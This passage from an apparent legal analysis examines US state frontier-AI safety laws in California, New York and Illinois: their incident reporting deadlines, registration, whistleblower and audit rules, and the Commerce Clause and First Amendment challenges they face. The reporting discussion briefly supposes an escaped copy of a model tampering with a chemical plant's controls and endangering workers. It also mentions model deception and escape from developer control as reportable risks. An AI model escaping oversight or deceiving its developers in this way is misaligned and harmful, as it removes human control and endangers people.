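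The company must report to DIGIT in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. By the same time, it must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It has until Tuesday, March 16, to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each state requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and the company can amend its report later. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72-hour rule a "marked departure" from California's law. In practice, a company covered in all three states will have to prepare its report within three days, even though California allows another twelve.

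Now suppose that at 3 p.m. on the same Monday the engineers discover that the copy has also been changing the controls of a chemical plant, putting workers there in immediate danger. The company has until 3 p.m. on Tuesday to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. All three laws contain this 24-hour rule in nearly the same words, so one warning would probably satisfy them all. The company should still send the states their reports.

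It can be harder to tell when the reporting period starts. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois counts from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York counts from that point or from when the developer determines that one has occurred. If the engineers had only an unexplained gap in the logs on Monday and found the cause on Wednesday, the 72 hours would probably run from Wednesday. But the National Law Review guide warns companies not to assume they can wait until an investigation is complete.

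Read literally, the 24-hour rule, like the duty to report incidents, does not cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the thieves are about to use the model in an attack. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone.

Each law also allows for a future federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. California and New York could let a company follow the federal rule instead of their own incident deadlines, although the company would still have to send New York copies. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its whole Act, but only if that rule also required equivalent audits.

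### Registration and whistleblowers

Registration gives New York and Illinois a record of who owns and is responsible for each large developer. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only name owners of at least half of the developer. Both kinds of company must file again when ownership of the model changes or other information in the filing changes materially.

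California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not silence or punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who reported monthly updates on any investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

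The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem. An engineer on a sales product who found a suppressed test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which both statutes preserve. California gives covered employees more help in court than the Illinois Act does. For example, once an employee shows that reporting a problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A successful plaintiff can also recover attorney's fees.

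### The Illinois audit

From 2028, the Illinois Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting, because that comes under a different section. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

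The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must supply all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

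State officials may see less than the auditor. The Act entitles them to the report, but the developer can redact it in the same ways as public documents. The original RAISE Act was stricter about the safety plan, since it gave state officials access on request to a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift away from relying only on documents and compliance claims from the developer. That is a real change, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed its plan, and could truthfully report full compliance with a plan that permits the release of a very dangerous model.

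### Plans that companies write themselves

The three laws mostly require a company to follow a plan it writes itself. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, complained that "AI companies grade their own homework", according to the website anintent, which took the remark from another outlet. The Illinois audit has an outsider do some of the checking, but the company still writes the plan being checked.

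The duty to comply may discourage ambitious plans, because a company risks a penalty whenever it breaks a precise promise but has little to fear if it promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards." New York's demand for detail should help somewhat. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which seems fair, since a company can satisfy SB 53 without meeting any outside safety standard.

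Defenders can reply that legislatures have no settled technical standard to mandate. Developers have not agreed on how to test how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or on what score would make it too dangerous to release. A statute that fixed today's tests could require the wrong ones for years. Audits start late for a similar reason, and MultiState notes that the 2028 date gives people roughly a year and a half to build the expertise they will need. Disclosure can begin sooner. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made that practice an enforceable duty. The working group that Newsom convened after his veto had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities.

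This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to leave out a ban on unreasonable risk, because courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases without a technical standard. Courts do, however, rely on what careful companies in an industry usually do, and frontier developers have only a few years of practice to compare. Under such a ban, a company might not learn that its release decision was unlawful until after a lawsuit. Published frameworks should make comparison easier by showing courts and legislatures which precautions most developers take. For now, a developer can obey all three laws while taking precautions that its competitors would consider inadequate.

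## Whether a state may regulate conduct beyond its borders

A New York law can bind a company that trains its models in Texas and makes its decisions in San Francisco. The Constitution does not directly address whether a state may do this. The main limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A company can challenge a state law under this rule by showing that the law discriminates against outsiders, controls business in other states, or burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state's residents. The leading cases concern milk, beer, melons and pork, so applying them to AI developers takes some extrapolation.

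### Discrimination against outsiders

A state may not use its laws to shield local businesses from competitors elsewhere. New York once guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price for milk and barred milk from other states unless the farmers there had received the same price. This kept farmers with lower costs from undercutting New Yorkers, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the ban in *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935). Such protectionist laws rarely survive. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026) explains that a state can save one only by showing that it is narrowly tailored and advances a legitimate local purpose.

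The frontier laws mostly pass the test for discrimination against out-of-state companies, because a developer owes the same duties wherever it has its headquarters. California's law falls mainly on Californian companies, which makes a protectionist motive implausible. New York and Illinois mostly regulate companies from other states, but that alone isn't discrimination. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), Maryland had barred oil producers from running retail gas stations. Maryland had no oil producers, so the ban fell entirely on companies from other states. The Supreme Court upheld it because gas station chains from other states were free to take over the business.

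New York's exemption for academic research is more open to challenge, since it covers colleges in New York but not Stanford. A university elsewhere that trained a frontier model could argue that New York favors its own institutions. The state would answer that academic research doesn't compete for customers. Even if the university won, a court could extend the exemption or strike it down, leaving the duties on companies in place.

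### Control of business in other states

Challengers can also argue that a law is invalid because it controls commerce outside the state, even if it treats everyone alike. The language that best supports them comes from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required out-of-state beer shippers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, so a shipper that wanted to cut its prices in Massachusetts had to consider its promise to Connecticut. The Supreme Court struck the law down. According to the Congressional Research Service, it held that a state may not apply a statute to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside them. The Court also said that judges should consider what would happen if other states passed similar laws.

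A broad reading of *Healy* would threaten many state laws that have large effects in other states. The pork industry argued for that reading in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of complying would fall first on companies in other states. The producers estimated that complying would raise costs at the farm by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that its control over farming in other states made it almost automatically invalid.

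All nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read *Baldwin* and *Healy* as cases about protectionism, in which states had tied local prices to prices elsewhere and so deprived outsiders of their competitive advantages. He noted that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior in other states. Income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules affect where companies build factories. The producers' rule would have cast doubt on all of these laws.

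The Court left some limits in place. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), a plurality had refused to enforce an Illinois securities law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished that case without rejecting it, noting that California's law applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California. He also gave examples of limits from elsewhere in the Constitution, including that a state may not prosecute a citizen of another state for acts committed there unless the person intended to cause harm in the prosecuting state and did so.

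The main duties in the California and Illinois laws do not depend on any stated link to the state, which leaves those laws with a weakness that New York's mostly avoids. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas, uses it only there, has no customers in Illinois, and fails to send Illinois an incident report. Penalizing that company would raise much the same problem as the law in *Edgar*. A court could avoid the problem by reading the Illinois Act to cover only developers that do some business in the state. That reading would still cover almost any company that sells a frontier model nationally.

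### Weighing burdens against benefits

The test for laws that treat everyone alike comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced it to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need. The Court ruled for the company. It held that an even-handed law that serves a legitimate local interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The burden a court will tolerate depends on the importance of the interest and on whether the state could serve it equally well with less effect on other states. The word "clearly" favors the state, since a law whose burden only slightly exceeds its benefits should survive.

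The pork producers also lost on this ground, but by five votes to four, and the five in the majority disagreed about why. The justices split over whether a court can weigh economic costs against moral and health benefits, and over whether the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Can a court weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
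|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case to the lower court |

Six justices thought courts could do the weighing, and five saw a substantial burden, but only four held both views.

Gorsuch wrote that choices between such different goods belong to voters and their representatives, and that the producers could ask Congress for a national rule. On the burden on interstate commerce, he, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan relied on *Exxon*. They reasoned that if some farms refused to give their pigs more room, others could comply and take over the Californian market, and that the Commerce Clause does not protect one company's preferred way of working. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the pork market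 was so interconnected that even farmers with no wish to sell in California would have to comply. He thought this distinguished the case from those involving ordinary effects across state lines.

A state could rely on *Exxon*, because if one developer withdrew from New York, its rivals would serve the customers it left behind. Frontier developers could use Roberts's reasoning, since customers in every state would get the changed model if New York forced a company to change how it trains its models.

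Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position is harder to predict for AI. She found that California's moral objection to cruelty could not be weighed against economic costs. The frontier laws aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which governments fairly often value in money, so she might find the comparison possible. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, or of how much a published safety framework reduces the chance, so a judge might still have little basis for making the comparison.

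### The ruling on Minnesota's drug prices

Challengers can still win by arguing that a state law controls conduct outside the state, as the Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) shows. Minnesota had barred makers of generic drugs from excessively raising the prices of drugs sold to consumers in the state. The manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers, and neither the manufacturers in the case nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that a Colorado manufacturer could be penalized for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

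The appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case continues. It concluded that Minnesota was probably violating the dormant Commerce Clause by controlling prices in transactions wholly outside the state, and that the challengers did not also have to show discrimination. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* called the decision one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality since *Pork Producers*. The court refused to rehear the case in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

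A federal district court in Illinois read *Pork Producers* differently and refused in 2025 to block a similar Illinois law. The court described that law as the inverse of California's, which regulated sales inside the state because of how farmers raised pigs elsewhere. It read *Pork Producers* as leaving open whether a state may, as Illinois did, regulate sales elsewhere because of their consequences inside the state. The Congressional Research Service reported that an appeal to the Seventh Circuit was still pending at the end of August 2026. A Seventh Circuit ruling would bind a federal district court hearing a challenge to SB 315, whereas the Eighth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois.

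The frontier laws do not set prices, so the Minnesota case, read narrowly, does not apply to them. But like Minnesota's law, they put duties on the company itself, whereas Proposition 12 bans a sale in California. They penalize a developer for violations such as breaking its own safety framework, which could happen at a data center in Texas. A cautious legislature could instead forbid companies to offer a model in the state unless they publish a framework and follow it. The practical effect would be nearly the same, but the law would look more like Proposition 12, which the Supreme Court upheld.

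### The argument from indivisible training

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that some state AI laws are unconstitutional because of how developers train models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains a frontier model in one long process and cannot train a different model for each state.
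2. A state rule that changes training therefore changes the model for people in every state.
3. No state may legislate for the others.
4. A state rule that changes training is therefore void.

Frazier argues that a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders even when Congress has failed to act, and he adds that people in other states could not vote for the legislators who pass such laws. As a sign of overreach, he quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor, who promised to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world".

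He offers no technical evidence that developers cannot divide training by state, but he is largely right about the first and most expensive stage. To make a separate model for Illinois, a developer would have to repeat that stage, which would take another 39 days on 30,000 chips in the earlier example. Later stages are easier to divide. A developer can copy the finished weights and fine-tune the copies to behave differently, usually for a small fraction of the original cost, although it would then have to test and maintain every version. It could therefore comply with a state rule about which requests a model must refuse by changing only that state's version, but a rule about what data may go into the initial training would affect every version made from those weights.

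The present laws may not change training at all. Frazier wrote that laws passed or proposed in New York and Colorado would probably force leading laboratories to alter how they train, but the final RAISE Act gives that prediction little support. A company can publish its framework, register and report incidents without changing how it trains, and the duty to follow the framework affects training only if the company has made promises about training.

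The claim that no state may legislate for the others has the most serious problem because it is ambiguous. It could mean that a state may not directly regulate transactions that have no connection to it. *Edgar* gives that reading some support, but a company that sells its model in New York has a clear connection to New York. The claim could also mean that one state's law may not, in practice, set the standard for the whole country. Frazier's conclusion depends on this broader reading, which the Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt as a general rule in *Pork Producers*.

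The pork producers made a similar argument about indivisibility. Processors sell the cuts from one hog to customers in many states, and a farmer cannot give extra space only to the part that will be sold in California. Developers have stronger facts, because a farmer can at least raise some pigs for California and others for everywhere else. They should use those facts to show a burden under *Pike*, rather than argue that indivisibility automatically invalidates a law. Roberts and three colleagues were willing to count such effects as a burden when they applied *Pike*.

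### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier (2026) has since suggested a way around *Pork Producers*. *The Obstruction Doctrine*, his paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a state law is unconstitutional if it closes off access to a national market, fragments a subject that needs a single national rule, or hinders a sustained federal effort. The doctrine is a proposal, not current law. Frazier says that courts have long applied its parts without a common name, but that it needs "a far denser evidentiary foundation", with more cases and historical work.

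He bases it on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because its officials thought the route already had enough service. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck, finding that the Washington law was mainly meant to prevent competition, not to make the highways safer or protect them from wear. The Court also noted that Congress had helped pay for interstate highways so that people could use them.

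Frazier's main objection to the RAISE Act is that frontier AI needs one national rule. He relies on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which Arizona had limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railroads had to break up long trains before Arizona and reassemble them on the far side. The Court held that only Congress could limit train length, even though Congress had declined to do so. Frazier argues that a patchwork of AI laws would likewise let the strictest state set the rules for the whole country. He objects to the vetoed SB 1047 for a different reason. It would have required developers to undergo audits, conduct risk assessments and have a means of shutting models down to gain access to California's market, wherever they did their work.

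The comparison with trains is the most persuasive part of the paper, since a company trains one model for the whole country much as a railroad runs one train across it. But Arizona's limit on train length disrupted the same train's journey through other states, while publishing a safety framework on a company's website doesn't interrupt its service in Nevada. A developer can also meet several states' minimum standards by following the strictest. The comparison would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, but the three frontier laws don't conflict in this way. The bus case is less similar, because none of these laws turns away a developer because the market already has enough of them.

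Frazier's claim that *Pork Producers* left the principles of market access and national uniformity untouched seems too confident. The majority discussed the train and truck cases and repeated an earlier statement that the Commerce Clause by itself rarely removes an entire field from the states, and does so only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods. It also urged "extreme caution" before courts use this implied power. A judge who followed that advice would probably hesitate to adopt a broader doctrine under a new name. The stakes would be considerable because, as Frazier accepts, striking down a state law that Congress has no power to replace may leave no rule at all.

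### Whether developers can tailor their services

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives the states' side. It cites *Pork Producers* for the rule that a law's effects outside the state do not by themselves make it invalid, then argues that technology has weakened the old objections to state regulation of the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal district court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell readers in New York from readers elsewhere, and so had to obey the law everywhere.

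Companies can now estimate a user's location, check identities and switch features on or off by state. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on certain pornography sites and recognized how much the internet had changed. If a company can comply with one state's law without redesigning its product for the others, that law burdens interstate commerce less.

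*Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it shows how the justices may think about technology but does not decide any Commerce Clause question. The larger difficulty is that tailoring changes what users in a state see, or whether they have access at all, but not how the developer trained the model. The Harvard Law Review essay does not address training. It describes state AI laws as generally regulating services to residents, not conduct wholly outside the state. That description fits a chatbot disclosure law well, but is less accurate for a law requiring a developer to tell Illinois about an incident inside a Texas laboratory.

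A developer that withdrew from Illinois might still have duties under that state's law, whereas one that withdrew entirely from New York would fall outside New York's law.

Most of the current duties require no tailoring, because a company can send a report to Illinois without changing anything for its users in Ohio. Tailoring matters only when a state tries to change the model itself. Frazier and the essay therefore disagree most sharply about a kind of rule that none of the three states imposes.

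### Two developers and four kinds of duty

The tests give different results for different duties and for companies in different places. The table compares a developer that trains in Texas and sells in New York with one headquartered in San Francisco. Its judgments are predictions, and they cover only the limits on a state's power to regulate beyond its borders, not free-speech objections to disclosure like those in xAI's lawsuits.

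| Duty | New York's power over the Texas developer | California's power over the San Francisco developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety documents | Probably valid, since they describe a model on sale in New York | Very probably valid |
| Report to the state | Probably valid for a model on sale in New York; doubtful for one used only in Texas | Very probably valid, even for unreleased models |
| Hire an outside auditor | Probably valid, though more costly; New York has no such rule now | Probably valid; California has no such rule now |
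| Not train or release a dangerous model | A ban on release in New York is defensible; a ban on training in Texas probably is not | A strong claim to authority, but a heavy burden on customers elsewhere |

New York's best argument is that it sets conditions for a product sold to New Yorkers, as California did for pork. That argument supports a ban on releasing a dangerous model in New York, because the company could still sell it in other states, but not a ban on training the model in Texas. New York could respond that its residents would be among the victims if the model escaped or was stolen. This is a real interest, but the same reasoning would let every state regulate every dangerous laboratory in the country.

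California's position is stronger because states have general authority over people and property within their territory. A San Francisco company makes its main safety decisions in California, even if its chips are in Texas. California could therefore defend a duty to report on an unreleased model more easily than Illinois could. This advantage would shrink if the company moved its headquarters out of the state. New York and Illinois do not have the same advantage, because a San Francisco developer is an out-of-state company there, just as a Texan one is.

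An audit imposes a larger burden than a report, but Illinois has avoided the mistake Arizona made in *Pike*. Arizona lost largely because it required a company to do work in the state that the company could do more efficiently elsewhere. Illinois's audit can take place at the developer's own premises, so a company in California doesn't need an office in Illinois to comply.

### A *Pike* balance for incident reporting

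Suppose the Texas developer sues to block New York's 72-hour reporting rule for critical safety incidents. The rule treats companies alike wherever they are based, and protecting residents from disasters is a legitimate local interest. The developer must therefore show that the rule substantially burdens interstate commerce, and then that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit to New York.

The burden of paperwork alone is unlikely to be enough to invalidate a state law. Suppose a company's first report on an incident takes 200 hours of staff time, adapting it for each further state takes 20, and an hour costs $200. A company that already reports to California would spend an extra $4,000 per incident to report to New York. Under *Healy*, courts also consider what would happen if every state passed a similar law. Reporting an incident to all fifty states would take 1,180 hours and cost $236,000.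 These figures are invented, but the true ones would have to be far higher to be a serious burden on a company with $500 million in revenue. The definition of an incident is also narrow, so reports should be rare.

To show a larger burden, the developer would need evidence of harm to its service or to the wider market. Time records from real incidents might show that engineers had to stop containing a problem to help lawyers describe it. The developer could also look for contradictory demands from different states, or for customers elsewhere who lost access because of the rule. Its best evidence might be that a state agency had let a report on a security weakness become public. Attackers could have used the report against the company's customers across the country, which would be a much more serious burden than the hours spent writing it.

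New York would have to show that its officials can do something useful with a report. It could point to past incidents, perhaps involving cyberattacks, in which early notice let a government warn hospitals or utilities in time. It would also want proof that developers had kept similar incidents secret, and that DIGIT has staff who understand the reports and a plan for acting on them. The narrow definition of an incident weakens the state's case, because New York cannot claim the benefit of an early warning about stolen model weights.

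The developer would then argue that New York could protect its residents just as well with less trouble for companies, by accepting a copy of the report to California or adopting a single form with the other states. A shared form is a good idea, and a court might ask why New York has not adopted one. A copy of the report to California is a poorer substitute, because California's deadline is much later.

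On this evidence, New York should win under any of the approaches in *Pork Producers*. Gorsuch, Thomas and perhaps Barrett would decline to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Sotomayor and Kagan would probably see no substantial burden. Roberts and the three justices who joined him would be willing to weigh burden against benefit, but to rule against New York they would have to find a modest reporting cost clearly excessive.

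A ban on releasing a dangerous model would be much harder to defend under *Pike*. The state would need test results showing that the model was dangerous. It would also have to explain how a ban limited to New York protects New Yorkers, when someone in New Jersey could use the same model to attack them. A ban on releasing the model anywhere would protect them better, but it would burden interstate commerce far more.

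## Whether a state may compel developers to publish safety information

A duty to publish safety information can violate the First Amendment even if it barely burdens interstate commerce. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent, for companies as well as people. When California orders a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, it makes the company speak on a subject the state has chosen. The amendment mentions only Congress, but courts apply it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress can authorize a state law that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise bar, but it cannot authorize a state to violate the First Amendment. A federal law requiring the same safety documents would face the same objection.

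### Three levels of review

Courts review laws that compel speech at three levels of strictness, and the choice of level often decides the case.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

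For other commercial speech, courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that its law advances a substantial interest without reaching much further than necessary.

The strict test applies when a state compels noncommercial speech, such as an opinion on a political question. The law must then be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling state interest, and few laws are. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the centers' own services and because abortion is a controversial subject. It ruled for the centers without applying the strict test, since the notice failed even the intermediate one.

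A frontier developer will therefore want a court to treat its safety documents as opinion, while a state will want the court to treat them as product information. When it is unclear which category applies, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The closest precedent for requiring a company to describe its own policies comes from a challenge to AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether and how the company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, describe any policies on these subjects, and count the posts the company had flagged in each category. Companies that omitted or misrepresented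 the required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp. sued, and a district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in September 2024.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith rejected the state's argument that the report was merely a transparency measure, because it would make companies reveal their views on contested political questions, such as whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation. His objection applied even though the law let companies have no policy on these subjects. He also didn't think it was enough that customers might find the information useful. Customers might also want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, he noted, but a law compelling that disclosure would not get lenient review.

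The court applied the strict test and found that the law probably went further than necessary, because a company could say whether it moderated a category of speech without publishing a definition of it. California had not argued that the law could pass that test. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to submit their terms of service and explain how they enforced them, if they did not have to address controversial categories.

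In a safety framework, as in the AB 587 report, a company must describe its policies under headings that the state wrote, some of which require it to give opinions. For example, people disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control, but a company that thinks this is far-fetched must still publish how it manages the risk. The frontier laws go further than AB 587 because they also require large developers to have a policy and follow it.

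The differences mostly favor the states. A framework concerns the dangers of the company's own product, and Smith accepted that product warnings can be commercial speech. Frameworks also address less contested subjects, since Americans disagree bitterly about what counts as hate speech but almost nobody defends helping terrorists make nerve agents. The major developers published frameworks before any state required them, presumably in part to reassure customers, which suggests an economic motive. Even under the strict test, a state could argue that it aims to prevent mass deaths, a far weightier purpose than helping people choose a social network.

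Still, a court may block a reporting requirement even if the report is called a risk assessment. A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had blocked another California law, which required online platforms to report on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material and on how they would reduce it. In a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, the court objected that this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". Most of the risks covered by the frontier laws do not come from what a model tells its users, but the risk of expert-level help with a weapon does.

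### Climate risk and catastrophic risk

A newer decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is probably more worrying for the states. In it, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws on November 9, 2026. SB 261 required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and what they had done to reduce them (Mondaq, *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*, 2025). SB 253 required larger companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions.

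The court voted two to one to let California require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these as facts about a company's operations and applied the intermediate test. But it found that the state probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to publish the climate-risk reports. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court thought the risk reports called for predictive, subjective and possibly ideological judgments, so it applied the strict test, which SB 261 failed.

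A developer assessing catastrophic risk also has to predict a harm that may never happen and describe how it is responding. California could answer that SB 261 concerned climate risks to a company's finances, while SB 53 concerns the risks a company's products pose to other people. The distinction is sensible and fits the court's willingness to allow disclosure of a company's own emissions. But a company's financial risks are also its own affairs, and that did not save SB 261. California would do better to show that SB 53 calls for facts wherever possible.

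The dissenting judge in *Sanchez* would have blocked all of SB 253, and National Law Review suggests that the disagreement could lead a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review the decision.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering a challenge to California's AB 2013, a disclosure law written for AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of the data used to develop any system released since January 2022, covering 12 listed kinds of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). It is separate from SB 53 and does not require disclosures about catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, challenged the law in the federal court for the Central District of California on December 29, 2025. The company argues that the law compels speech, destroys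 the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, reasoning in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that they help people decide whether to use or rely on a model. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he also complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a company to show that it will probably win.

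xAI appealed. It wants the strict test, while California wants *Zauderer*. *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also argues for *Zauderer*, on the ground that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something. The state has support from a free-speech organization too. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that users need such information to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

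The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure rules on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result, and the court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI (2026) also filed a brief in a drug-industry case at the Supreme Court, citing *NIFLA* to warn against creating new categories of speech with weaker protection.

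Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could endanger the frontier laws in all three states. The headline overstates the risk, because a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, although judges there would read it. A narrow win based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten the frontier laws less, and those laws let developers redact trade secrets. But Transformer is right that the reasoning matters as much as the result. Developers would have a better basis for challenging SB 53 if California won under the intermediate test than if it won under *Zauderer*.

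### Which duties are most exposed

The frontier laws impose several duties that involve speech, and a court may treat them differently. The assessments in this table are predictions, because none of the rulings above concerned a frontier law.

| Duty | Nearest comparison | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Laws against fraud and false advertising | Low for claims to customers; higher for political argument |
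| Report the facts of an incident to a state agency | Accident and data-breach reports | Low |
| Publish test results | A company's own emissions figures, which the Ninth Circuit let California require | Moderate |
| Publish one's own judgment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports, which it did not | High |

The ban on false statements compels nobody to speak, and the states have exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. But if a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe were nonsense, and a state sued over the article, it would be punishing a political opinion. A state could much more easily justify suing over a false claim that a model had passed an outside test for biological risk.

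Requiring developers to send a report to an agency does not by itself avoid First Amendment scrutiny, since AB 587's reports also went to the attorney general. Incident reports are safer from challenge because they are short and mostly factual. The hardest case would be deception by a model, because the company has to judge whether the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer that reports its model correctly answered 70 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses is stating a fact about a product, even if experts dispute its importance. If the developer must also say whether that score makes a catastrophe more likely, and what score would be too high, it is giving an opinion. Current laws require risk summaries and safety frameworks that together call for both facts and opinions.

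If a court struck down a requirement that developers publish their judgments, the state could still require them to publish facts, such as their evaluation scores, whether they have set a threshold, and the names of any outside evaluators, without asking them to defend their choices. These disclosures would be less informative. They would also weaken developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, since the public would have fewer published promises to check.

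### The Colorado and Minnesota suits

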